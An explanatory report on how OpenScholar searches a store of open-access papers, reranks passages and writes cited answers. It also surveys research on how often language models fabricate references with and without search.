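# How OpenScholar retrieves and synthesizes open-access papers to answer scientific questions

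## What OpenScholar is and the problem it addresses

OpenScholar is a system that answers scientific questions using research papers, which it cites. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle built it and made its parts public. If a user asks which methods exist for correcting motion in brain scans, for example, OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, which anyone can read for free, for relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer from them, with numbered references to the passages. The team posted a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the work on 4 February 2026.

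Scientists publish millions of papers a year, and nobody can keep up with more than a small fraction of them. General-purpose chatbots can write plausible summaries of research, but according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), they often cite irrelevant work or invent sources when a user asks for supporting evidence. An invented source is worse than a missing one because the reader has to search for the paper before learning that it doesn't exist.

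### How a language model comes to invent a reference

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit the text. Afterwards, the model no longer has the text, only what its parameters retain, which researchers call its parametric memory. If a user asks a question and supplies nothing else, the model generates its answer from parametric memory, one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far.

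Next-word prediction is poorly suited to bibliographic references. A model thoroughly learns their regular format (surnames, a year, a title, a journal), but the details are nearly arbitrary, since nothing about a finding determines the third author's surname. If a paper appears in thousands of reference lists, the correct continuation is also the most likely one. For a paper that few texts mention, the model has learned little beyond the format, so it fills in names and title words that suit the topic, without checking the result against a catalogue. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes some plausible falsehoods of this kind to next-word prediction and acknowledges that later stages of training, which should remove them, do not fully succeed. Fabrication is not inevitable, however, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

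The errors that researchers find largely fit this account. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from two OpenAI models. They found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to fictitious titles. Models also get details of real papers wrong. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined cases where a model had named a real paper with a working identifier. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the coauthors.

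### The authors' count of fabricated citations

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens on the sort of question their system is meant for. They tested three language models without search: OpenAI's GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which Meta lets anyone download, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote an answer and listed the titles of the papers it cited, and the researchers checked whether those papers exist. They ran the same check on OS-8B, the version of OpenScholar that uses the team's own 8-billion-parameter model.

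| Model | Papers cited per answer, computer science | Fabricated | Papers cited per answer, biomedicine | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |
| OS-8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |

About one in twenty of the papers that GPT-4o cited in biomedicine was real. The larger Llama model did noticeably better than the smaller one in computer science but hardly better in biomedicine. Even when the cited papers were real, most of their abstracts did not support the statements they were cited for.

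The most widely repeated figure for GPT-4o's rate is 78–90%, from Asai and colleagues' abstract. The University of Washington and the journal's press notice, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), both repeated that range in 2026. The range in the paper's table is wider, with GPT-4o reaching 94.8%.

The comparison is between a system that can search a library of papers and models that can't, so it measures how much searching helps but leaves open whether OpenScholar's particular way of searching is a good one. Fabrication rates also depend heavily on the task. When Walters and Wilder asked GPT-4 for short reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, it fabricated 18% of its references. Its successor's rate on the OpenScholar questions is four times as high, probably because those questions are narrower and rely on more recent papers. That is more likely than the model having become so much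 worse.

### Fabricated references in newer models

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, objected that the published comparisons include no current one. Newer models do fabricate less. Akari Asai, the lead author of OpenScholar, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for a *Nature* news article, and Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* carries an excerpt: without internet access GPT-5 fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, half the number for GPT-4o. (That fits the 78.7% in the table, although "muddled" presumably takes in references to real papers with wrong details.)

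Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, used a design fairly close to the original with a later model. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and publication details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, again without search. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references matched a real paper and 12.4% had no acceptable match in four databases; at high effort, the figures were 84.8% and 6.8%. The remainder were possible matches. A failed match does not prove that a paper doesn't exist, so the true share of invented references may be lower. However, the 1,000 papers came from leading journals between 1999 and 2021, so the model had ample opportunity to learn this literature in training.

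Models did worse on harder material. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The models fabricated a reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses, and the five models first released in 2026 still did so in 35.3% of theirs. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. These rates may overstate how often models fabricate references in everyday use, because 50 of the 69 published passages originally had a fabricated reference there, and there may be no obvious real paper that fits. GPT-4o, also among the 26 models, named a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1% of its responses, so its fabrication rate was at most 53%, far below the 94.8%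 that Asai and colleagues found in biomedicine.

A lower fabrication rate per reference does not necessarily mean fewer fabricated references per answer. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open models from 2025, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, with their 2026 successors in a test without internet access. The newer models cite far more, and the number of fabricated references per answer rose in every pair. The paper's explanation, a reasonable conjecture, is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing when they no longer have those tools.

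The rate drops steeply with search. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for the magnetic order of 18 materials (how the magnetic moments point and how the pattern repeats), keeping the model fixed and varying the evidence. When the model answered from memory, 25% of the checkable orders it reported rested on titles that led to no indexed paper. The share fell to 2% when the prompt included abstracts from a single literature search, and to zero for an agent that searched repeatedly and read full papers. The sample is small (the 95% interval around the 25% is 14% to 39%), but the difference is too large to be explained by that.

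Search alone does not stop language models from fabricating references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten commercial systems with search, most of them older than GPT-5. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, so they had probably never existed. The overall rate was 10.7% for agents that write long reports after many searches and 4.8% for models that search once. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested tools on cardiology and found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated 17% of the references, all after the eleventh.

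One likely reason is that a model with a search tool can still write from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search on, for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for much-cited ones. If the models had taken every detail from search results, this gap should have been much smaller, though search engines are also slow to index new papers. Other systems tie citations closely to search results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports on 22,315 web addresses that a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, cited with search on, all of which had appeared in its search results.

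### Retrieval-augmented generation

The general technique of finding relevant text first, and giving it to the language model along with the question, is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Asai and colleagues write its standard form as

y, **C** = G(x, R(x, **D**))

Here x is the question and **D** is the paper store, which contains the processed papers and their search index. The retriever R takes x and **D** and returns a set of passages **P** = {p₁, …, p_N}, each a block of text from a paper. The generator G is a language model that takes x and **P** and produces the answer y and a set of citations **C** = c₁, …, c_K. Each citation must correspond to a particular passage in **P**.

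That last condition addresses fabrication. A model working from memory has to compose its references, but here the model only has to cite numbered passages supplied with the question, all of which come from real papers. The zeros in the table above therefore follow almost by definition. Ai2's November 2024 announcement, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024), describes OS-8B as grounded in real papers "by construction". According to the same announcement, however, the generator still has its parametric memory and occasionally names a paper that the search did not find, which may not exist. The public demo shows such citations without a link.

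RAG also suits science because the store can include papers published after the model's training ended, and readers can open the cited passage and check it. The team learned early on that the store's contents matter. Asai told the University of Washington that a first attempt, which combined a language model with Google's search data, tended to cite papers that were not the most relevant, only one paper, or a random blog post. The team then decided to build on a collection of scientific papers.

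The retriever compares the question with the passages in the store and picks out those closest in meaning, while two outside search services contribute further candidates. A second model, the reranker, reads each candidate together with the question and scores its relevance. The ten best passages go to the generator, or five if the question concerns a single paper. The generator writes a draft with citation markers, then up to three criticisms of that draft, called self-feedback. It revises the draft for each criticism in turn, after a new search if the criticism points to missing material. Finally, it checks the answer for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds citations from the passages it has. The formula above covers only one search and one draft. OpenScholar adds reranking, revision and the citation check to standard RAG.

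### Three versions and two scores

Any sufficiently capable language model can serve as the generator, and Asai and colleagues tested three. OS-8B uses a Llama 3.1 8B model that they trained further on examples the system had produced. OS-70B uses Llama 3.1 70B as Meta released it, and OS-GPT4o uses GPT-4o. All three use the same paper store and search models. Some comparisons are more informative than the count of fabricated citations. For example, comparing GPT-4o alone with OS-GPT4o shows what the rest of the system contributes, because both use the same language model. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may change the model behind its service, which would make OS-GPT4o's results impossible to reproduce exactly.

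OpenScholar's developers built ScholarQABench, a set of scientific questions and scoring methods, for their tests. Two scores recur in the tests. The correctness score measures how well an answer matches an expert's reference answer or list of required points. Citation F1 measures how well the citations support the text, and is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

The second score, citation F1, is included because a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. A system that fabricates no papers could therefore still have a poor citation F1. In Sun and Peng's experiment, the searching agent cited no untraceable titles, but the abstracts of the papers it cited contradicted its claim in 7% of cases.

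### Authors and releases

Akari Asai led the project as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and later joined Ai2 as a research scientist. The senior author, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, holds posts at both institutions. Their co-authors include researchers at Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of North Carolina and Stanford. The preprint was titled *OpenScholar: Synthesizing Scientific Literature with Retrieval-Augmented LMs*, and the *Nature* version is titled *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*. The authors offer OpenScholar as an aid to human experts and do not claim that such a system can fully automate literature synthesis.

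Earlier systems for the same job mostly relied on commercial language models or on search services whose workings are not public. The OpenScholar team released its code, trained language model, retriever and reranker, paper store and index, training data, ScholarQABench, and tools for expert evaluation. In 2024, Asai said that this was, to the team's knowledge, the first open release of a complete pipeline for a scientific assistant. A free demo also went online, and Turner says it has drawn more than 30,000 users and 90,000 questions.

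Ai2 has since developed a successor to OpenScholar called ScholarQA, which became the report-writing feature of its research assistant, Asta. It is also extending the approach to multi-step searches with a model named DR Tulu. It has made the index of full-text passages available to other developers through the API of Semantic Scholar, its search engine for papers.

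## The store of 45 million open-access papers

OpenScholar searches a store of papers assembled before anyone asks a question. The store's contents limit what the system can answer, although the two outside search services can fill some of the gaps. Some earlier systems searched only a small part of the literature, such as preprints from 2023 and 2024. Asai and colleagues wanted broad coverage, and to their knowledge theirs is the largest openly released store of scientific papers.

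### From PDF to clean text

Most papers circulate as PDFs. A PDF records where each character sits on the page but usually not which characters form a paragraph, a caption or a footnote, so software has to work that out. Ai2's Semantic Scholar does this continually. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades et al., 2023) describes a pipeline that takes in documents from many sources, extracts their text and bibliographic details, and identifies which author is which.

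The Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus (S2ORC) packages this material for researchers. Its first release, described in *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), covered 81.1 million English-language papers from hundreds of publishers and archives. It included the full text of 8.1 million open-access papers, and only abstracts and bibliographic data for the rest.

OpenScholar uses peS2o, a cleaned derivative of S2ORC that two OpenScholar co-authors had made for training language models. *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) lists the cleaning rules. A program called Grobid extracts section headings and paragraphs, and everything else is discarded, including figures, tables and reference lists. A full paper is kept only if it is in English, was published after 1969, and has at least five paragraphs and 500 words. Older papers are excluded because they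 often exist only as scans, and software that reads scans makes errors that can't be corrected afterwards.

Other rules filter out garbled text. They remove any section whose words are, on average, extremely rare on the web. They also discard a paper if its most frequent word contains anything but letters or makes up 7.5% or more of the text. The most frequent word in ordinary English is "the", which usually stays below that share, so a higher share suggests that the extraction went wrong.

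The loss of tables probably matters most for OpenScholar. Papers often report their main numerical results in a table and mention only one or two of them in the text. If a user asks which of five methods for correcting motion in brain scans left the smallest error, the store may contain the sentence that introduces the comparison but not the numbers. Omitting tables was reasonable for peS2o's original purpose, which was to teach a model fluent scientific English, but it is a bigger problem for a system that answers questions.

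### How many of the papers are complete

peS2o also takes in records that consist of a title and an abstract, under similar rules. The abstract must be in English and have between 50 and 1,000 words. Version 2 of the dataset added a filter for abstracts from scanned pages, where the software often puts spaces inside words ("A b stra ct"). Any abstract with more than four such fragments goes. The number of these records fell from 59.5 million in version 1 to 30.7 million in version 2, while the number of full papers stayed the same.

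The statistics that Soldaini and Lo give for version 2 show how the two types of record compare:

| Type of record | Papers | Words | Average words per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 8.3 million | 36.3 billion | about 4,380 |
| Title and abstract only | 30.7 million | 5.9 billion | about 190 |

Only about one in five papers is included in full, though those papers supply 86% of the words. Version 3, the source of the 45 million figure in descriptions of OpenScholar, also contains abstract-only records. Its exact make-up is harder to establish, but the number of passages allows a rough estimate. A full paper of average length yields about 18 passages and an abstract usually one. If full papers in version 3 are about as long as those in version 2, the 234 million passages that Asai and colleagues report would come from roughly 11 million full papers and 34 million abstracts.

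For most of the 45 million papers, OpenScholar therefore searches only the abstract. This may do little harm when the question is broad, since an abstract gives a paper's main finding. It is a much bigger handicap when the answer is a detail of the method, such as the dose in an experiment or the reason for excluding some participants, because abstracts rarely include these.

### Splitting papers into passages

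A whole paper is too long to be a useful unit of search. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, would have to average over the introduction, methods, results and discussion, and the generator would have to read thousands of words to find the relevant few. Asai and colleagues therefore follow an earlier project by their co-author Rulin Shao and split the main text into blocks of 250 words, counting anything between two spaces as a word. They attach the paper's title to each block to form a passage.

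The title supplies context that a block often lacks. In a paper on motion in brain scans, a block from the methods section may describe cameras and reflective markers without mentioning the brain. Attaching the title moves the block's embedding closer to that of a question about brain scans.

Cutting at a fixed length is simple and works for any paper, but it ignores the structure of the text. A cut can fall in the middle of a sentence or between a claim and its qualification. For example, one block might end with the finding that a method halved the error, and the next might begin with the caveat that this held only for adults. If the search returns only the first block, the generator doesn't receive the caveat. A block may also refer to "the second approach" when only the previous block names it.

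The blocks do not overlap. If each block shared half its text with the next, fewer arguments would be split between blocks, but full papers would produce nearly twice as many passages, and the search index would grow to match. Asai and colleagues do not report testing other block lengths or overlapping blocks, so it is unknown how much harm the splits do in practice.

### Embeddings and the size of the index

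The retriever, an existing model that the team trained further on scientific text, computes an embedding for every passage in advance. When a question arrives, it embeds only the question and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest. Computing hundreds of millions of embeddings takes a lot of machine time, but the team had to do it only once per version of the store.

Descriptions of the system differ on how many passages the store contains. The preprint gives 234 million in its account of the method and 237 million in its introduction, while Asai rounded the number to about 250 million in the announcement. A summary on a University of Wisconsin–Madison data science site, written after the *Nature* publication, gives about 236 million. These differences are too small to affect the rest of this report.

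The preprint does not give the length of an embedding, so the size of the index has to be an estimate. The retriever has 110 million parameters, and models of that size typically produce 768 numbers per text. If that is the case here, and each number takes 4 bytes, the sum is

234,000,000 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 719 billion bytes

or about 720 GB, before counting the text of the passages. Storing each number in 2 bytes would halve this.

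A disk of that size is cheap, but a straightforward search compares the question with every passage, and a drive that reads 5 GB per second would need almost two and a half minutes to read 720 GB for each question. The whole index should therefore be in working memory, but most laptops have between 8 and 64 GB. Compressing the index or searching only the most promising groups of passages requires much less memory, but either method may miss some of the closest matches.

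The language model is small by comparison. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model in OS-8B takes about 16 GB, which fits on one good graphics card. The store is therefore a bigger obstacle than the model to running all of OpenScholar locally. Asai and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that the index needs a lot of memory. For their main experiments, they retrieved the initial passages beforehand and published them. Other researchers can download those passages and rerun the drafting and revision without loading the index, but only for questions that the team has already searched.

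### The two versions of the store

The team released two stores, each with its text and index. The first uses peS2o version 2 and has 39 million papers up to 3 January 2023. The second uses version 3 and has 45 million papers up to October 2024. People usually quote the 45 million figure for OpenScholar, but the benchmark results in the preprint come from the older store, because the team had built most of its questions and models before version 3 was ready.

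The store's age affects how to read the scores. Experts wrote the scoring lists for the computer science questions in July 2024. The questions with full expert answers date from September 2024, and their writers were instructed to ask about the most recent literature. By then the store was about 20 months out of date, so papers from 2023 and 2024 could reach the generator only through the live searches.

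Asai and colleagues checked whether the retriever, which they had trained on version 2, worked with the newer store. They ran the same computer science questions against both stores and compared the publication years of the top 20 papers for each question. With version 3, many of the retrieved papers dated from 2023 and 2024. This would be expected, because the retriever learns which texts resemble each other rather than memorizing a list of papers, and most new papers use largely familiar vocabulary. The team could therefore extend the store by embedding new papers, without retraining the retriever.

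The comparison shows that the retriever finds newer papers, which the authors describe as relevant. But a distribution of years can't show whether these papers fit the questions better than the older ones they displaced, or whether answers improved. A downloaded store also does not update itself, so as of December 2026, version 3 lacks more than two years of research.

### Papers behind paywalls

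The team left paywalled papers out of the store to respect licences and copyright. According to Asai, this can make answers significantly worse in fields where more of the literature is paywalled. Asai doesn't name these fields, but chemistry, much of engineering and the humanities are likely candidates, because their researchers have been slower to post free copies than physicists or computer scientists. ScholarQABench can't measure this loss, because all its questions come from computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Asai suggests that later systems might use paywalled papers responsibly by linking to the publisher and restricting word-for-word copying.

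Some paywalled papers may still be in the store as abstracts. Soldaini and Lo describe peS2o as a collection of open-access papers, but their rules for abstract-only records do not require open access, and those records come from Semantic Scholar's general catalogue. The live searches can also add the abstract of a closed paper. In either case, OpenScholar can use the main findings given in the abstract, but not the rest of the paper.

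An experiment with other tools gives some idea of how much access can matter. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) started from a published review that had identified 102 articles using the term "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to find as many such articles as possible, once without a subscription and once after logging in through a university library. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles without a subscription and 82 with the library login, while Claude Code found 15 and then 79. Most of the gain came from journals on the platform of one publisher, Wiley, where Codex went from 21 of 62 articles to 53 and Claude Code from 12 to 53.

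Paywalls account for only part of this, because the login also got the agents past websites that had blocked them as automated visitors. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Software may be unable to reach articles that are free for human readers. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals are free to read after a year, but Claude Code found none of the 11 on the list before the login because the society's site refused its requests. Codex, which the site admitted, found 8.

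Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each agent once per condition, on a single topic. They tested only general-purpose tools and listed OpenScholar among the specialized systems they did not compare. Their agents also had to find every article that contains a phrase, whereas OpenScholar looks for a handful of good passages. The study's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much OpenScholar misses.

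Some of their observations do apply to OpenScholar's store. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing, often outside the title and abstract. A search for the phrase returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full text. OpenScholar has only the abstract for most of its papers, so it would presumably miss many such mentions too, even in papers that are free to read.

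The cleaning rules can also exclude a paper regardless of whether it is open access. Carlson and Ludlam's 1968 paper, which first described the mechanism of the Spanish plume, is too old for peS2o. It describes the plume as dry air above a moist layer, but later authors sometimes called the plume itself a moist layer. One of the AI-written reviews in the experiment repeated this mistake, even though the tool that wrote it had access to the 1968 paper. OpenScholar could find the paper only through its live searches.

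### Searching full text through the Semantic Scholar API

Few research groups can keep an index of this size in memory, but Ai2 has since provided a way to search full text without hosting one. The Semantic Scholar API, which lets other programs query the search engine, now includes a search for snippets of full text. A developer sends a question or phrase and gets back matching excerpts from papers, which a reranker and a generator can then process as usual. Ai2 says the search uses the index it developed for OpenScholar.

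The Semantic Scholar API's snippet search probably uses a different index from the one in the benchmark tests. In late 2024, the team announced in the notes with its code that it would open up the search behind the public demo. That search combines embeddings with word matching, which helps with rare names and abbreviations that an embedding may not distinguish. The API's snippets are also longer. They run to about 500 words, according to the documentation of semanticscholar, a Python library for the API, which is twice the length of the passages in the downloadable store.

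When the demo launched, Price (2024) noted in *Research Tools (Prototype)* that it answered only from open-access computer science papers. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, later released the code of OpenScholar's successor and paper indexes, which developers can download or access through public APIs.

With the API, someone building a similar system doesn't need hundreds of gigabytes of memory or have to embed new papers. But Ai2 can change the index at any time, so the same question may return different excerpts a few months later. Repeating an experiment exactly still requires a fixed store like the two the team released.

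## Searching the store and choosing the passages

The store holds 234 million passages, but the generator starts with only five or ten. The retriever and the live searches find candidates, and the reranker selects from them.

### Comparing embeddings

OpenScholar's retriever began as Contriever, a model that Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*. Contriever is a bi-encoder, meaning that it processes the question and the passage separately. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token in its context. The average of these lists is the text's embedding. Contriever uses the same network, f, for questions and passages, and the relevance score of a passage p for a question q is the dot product of their embeddings:

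s(q, p) = f(q) · f(p)

A dot product multiplies each number in one embedding by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. If a question had the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a passage with the embedding (0.5, 0.9) would score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02, and a passage with the embedding (0.9, −0.2) would score 0.38. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers.

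Older search methods match words instead. BM25, the best known of them, scores a text by how many of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. If the question is about "motion in brain scans", BM25 may miss a passage about "head movement during MRI". A bi-encoder can find that passage if its network has learned to place the two phrases close together.

A bi-encoder represents each 250-word passage with a single embedding, computed before the question is known. The dot product compares the embedding of the whole question with that of the whole passage, so it can't check whether a particular word in one fits a particular word in the other. This makes it better at finding passages on the right subject than at identifying which of them answer the question.

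### Training the retriever without labelled questions

One way to train a retriever is to have people mark which passages answer which questions, but for scientific papers this would take a great deal of experts' time. Izacard and colleagues avoided it with contrastive learning. They took pieces of text 256 tokens long and cut two random spans from each, which could overlap. They also deleted about a tenth of the tokens at random. One span then serves as the query and the other as the text to find, while spans from other documents serve as wrong answers, or negatives. The training loss for each pair is

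L(q, k₊) = −log [ exp(s(q, k₊)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, k₊)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(q, kᵢ)/τ) ) ]

Here q is the query span, k₊ is the other span from the same text, k₁ to k_K are the negatives, and τ is a constant. The paper omits the logarithm from the equation, presumably by mistake, since the InfoNCE loss it names normally has one. The fraction in the square brackets works like the probability of picking the right span from the whole set. The loss is close to zero when this probability is close to one, and grows as the probability shrinks.

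Izacard and colleagues set τ to 0.05, which magnifies small differences in score. If the right span scores 0.1 higher than a single negative, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With 100 negatives, each scoring 0.1 lower than the right span, the fraction drops to 0.07 and the loss rises to 2.7. A large set of negatives forces the network to make finer distinctions, and in their experiments retrieval generally improved as the number grew. They kept 131,072 embeddings from earlier training batches in a queue and reused them as negatives, because computing that many new ones at every step would require too much computation.

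Contriever, trained on Wikipedia and general web pages without labelled questions, found more of the relevant documents in its first 100 results than BM25 did on 11 of 15 test collections. On a collection about COVID-19, however, it found only 17% of the relevant documents that could have fitted into the first 100, while BM25 found 50%. Izacard and colleagues point out that their training text predates the pandemic. BM25 can match the word "COVID" without any training, but an embedding model can't link the word to related terms if its training text never included it.

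Specialized scientific vocabulary poses a similar problem. Asai and colleagues therefore continued training Contriever with the same method on peS2o version 2 (the source of the older store), news articles, and Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text. They trained for 500,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096, or about 2 billion pairs of spans. Contriever's original training used the same number of steps and half the batch size.

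This training matches fragments of the same text rather than questions with answers. A sentence stating a problem and one describing the equipment count as a match if they come from the same stretch of a paper, so the retriever mainly learns which texts share a subject. It is unclear how much the extra scientific training helped, because the tests of individual components all use the retriever in its final form. The COVID-19 result also qualifies the finding that the retriever still worked on papers from 2023 and 2024, since a field that forms around a new term may be harder to search until someone updates the retriever.

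### Two live searches

The retriever returns the 100 nearest passages in the store, and OpenScholar adds candidates from two outside services. One is Semantic Scholar's paper search, which works badly with long questions, so the generator first turns the question into keywords. If a user asks how to correct for motion in children's brain scans, the keywords might be "pediatric MRI motion correction". For each set of keywords, OpenScholar takes the ten most-cited matching papers and adds their abstracts to the candidates.

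The other service is You.com, a web search engine. OpenScholar sends it the question as the user wrote it and restricts the search to academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed. From the top ten results, OpenScholar adds the full text of open-access papers and the abstracts of the rest.

These searches add papers newer than those in the store, and the keywords can match rare names that a bi-encoder may confuse. But the searches also make the system harder to reproduce, since both services change their indexes and rankings over time.

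Live searches may contribute more passages than the store does. The store supplies 100 candidates, and ten open-access web results would add about 180 more if OpenScholar splits them in the usual way, into about 18 passages per full paper. Asai and colleagues put the total at more than 100 passages per question and sometimes as many as a thousand.

### Reading the question and passage together

Many of these candidates are on the right subject but don't help answer the question. Suppose a user asks which methods prevent motion in children's brain scans without sedation. A passage reporting that "we sedated all children to prevent motion" shares much of the question's vocabulary, so its embedding is probably close to the question's, even though the passage describes what the user wants to avoid.

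The reranker is a cross-encoder, which takes the question and the passage as one combined text. Inside the network, the representation of each token depends on all the other tokens, including those across the boundary between question and passage, so the model can relate "without sedation" to "sedated". A final layer turns the result into a single score:

r(q, p) = w · h(q, p) + b

In this formula, h(q, p) is a list of numbers that the network computes for the combined text, and training determines the weights w and the constant b.

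Nogueira and Cho (2019) described this design in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*. They retrieved about a thousand candidate passages for each question with a fast method such as BM25, then used BERT, a language model from Google, to estimate the probability that each passage was relevant, scoring each one separately. OpenScholar uses the same design with a better first stage.

Cross-encoders are too slow to search the whole store. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a system can compute a bi-encoder's embeddings in advance and reuse them, whereas a cross-encoder needs a full pass through the network for every pair of question and passage. If a graphics card could score 1,000 pairs per second, it would take one second to score a thousand candidates, but 65 hours to score 234 million passages for each question. With a short list of candidates, cross-encoders are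 fast enough for large commercial services, and the guide mentions that Walmart uses cross-encoders of this type in its product search.

How much a reranker improves accuracy depends on the material. Izacard and colleagues trained a version of Contriever on web search questions and added an existing cross-encoder trained on the same kind of question. They scored the ranking of the first ten results from 0 to 100. The average over 14 collections rose from 46.6 to 50.2. The score rose only from 67.7 to 69.2 on SciFact, which tests finding evidence for scientific claims, and from 16.5 to 17.1 on SciDocs, another collection of scientific papers. It rose by more than ten points on the COVID-19 collection but fell on two non-scientific collections. A general-purpose reranker therefore may not help much with scientific text, which is a good reason to train one for it.

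### Training the reranker on a language model's grades

Unlike the retriever, the reranker learned from examples of questions with relevant and irrelevant passages. Asai and colleagues produced these examples with a language model, Llama 3 70B. They generated questions from randomly chosen abstracts in peS2o and retrieved the top ten passages for each question. Llama then graded each passage's relevance from 1 to 5. Passages graded 4 or 5 became positive examples, and those graded 1 or 2 became negative ones. The team discarded passages graded 3, presumably because borderline passages are less useful for training and their grades are more likely to be wrong.

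The negative examples in this set are useful because they are much harder to reject than random passages from other fields. The retriever ranked all of them among the ten best in the store, so they resemble the question, and the reranker has to learn to distinguish them from relevant passages.

Using Llama's grades saved the cost of expert labelling, but it trained the reranker to reproduce Llama's judgments of relevance. A language model can identify passages that discuss the subject of a question, but it is less likely to identify which papers specialists regard as the standard source or which methods they consider obsolete. The training questions also differ from those of real users because each was based on a single abstract.

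According to Ai2's *OpenScholar Reranker*, the page that accompanies the released model, the team started from bge-reranker-large, an existing open model, and trained it for five passes through the new examples. The preprint gives the reranker's size as 340 million parameters, three times that of the retriever. That figure may be a mistake, because the released file in OpenSciLM's *OpenScholar_Reranker* takes up 2.24 GB, which would mean about 560 million parameters at 4 bytes each. Either way, the reranker is small compared with the 8-billion-parameter generator.

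### The limit per paper and the citation bonus

OpenScholar applies two further rules before choosing the final passages. The first limits each paper to three passages, so ten passages have to come from at least four papers. Without this limit, a long review article on the topic could supply most of the passages, and the answer would rely on one group's view.

OpenScholar also adjusts the relevance scores for the number of times other papers have cited each candidate's source. The preprint mentions only that it uses normalized citation counts. A programmer's adaptation of OpenScholar's reranking function, available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains a specific formula:

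final score = r(q, p) + c(p) / c_max

Here c(p) is the number of citations of the paper the passage comes from, and c_max is the highest number among the candidates for the question. The most cited paper gets a bonus of 1, and a paper with half as many citations gets 0.5.

Suppose a user asks how to correct motion in brain scans, and there are seven candidate passages, of which the generator takes five. Four of the candidates come from paper A. Paper C is an old, much-cited review, and paper D appeared this year.

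| Passage | Retriever's rank | Relevance score | Paper's citations | Bonus | Final score | Goes to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3.1 | 400 | 0.20 | 3.30 | yes |
| A2 | 3 | 2.9 | 400 | 0.20 | 3.10 | yes |
| A3 | 4 | 2.7 | 400 | 0.20 | 2.90 | yes |
| A4 | 2 | 2.5 | 400 | 0.20 | 2.70 | no (fourth from A) |
| C1 | 6 | 1.6 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 2.60 | yes |
| B1 | 7 | 2.4 | 100 | 0.05 | 2.45 | yes |
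| D1 | 5 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.01 | 2.01 | no |

The retriever's top five passages are the four from paper A and D1. The reranker's relevance scores move B1 from last place to fifth, ahead of D1. The limit of three passages per paper then excludes A4 and frees a place. On relevance alone, D1 would get that place, but the citation bonus lifts C1 above it. The generator therefore receives a passage from the old review instead of a more relevant one from the new paper.

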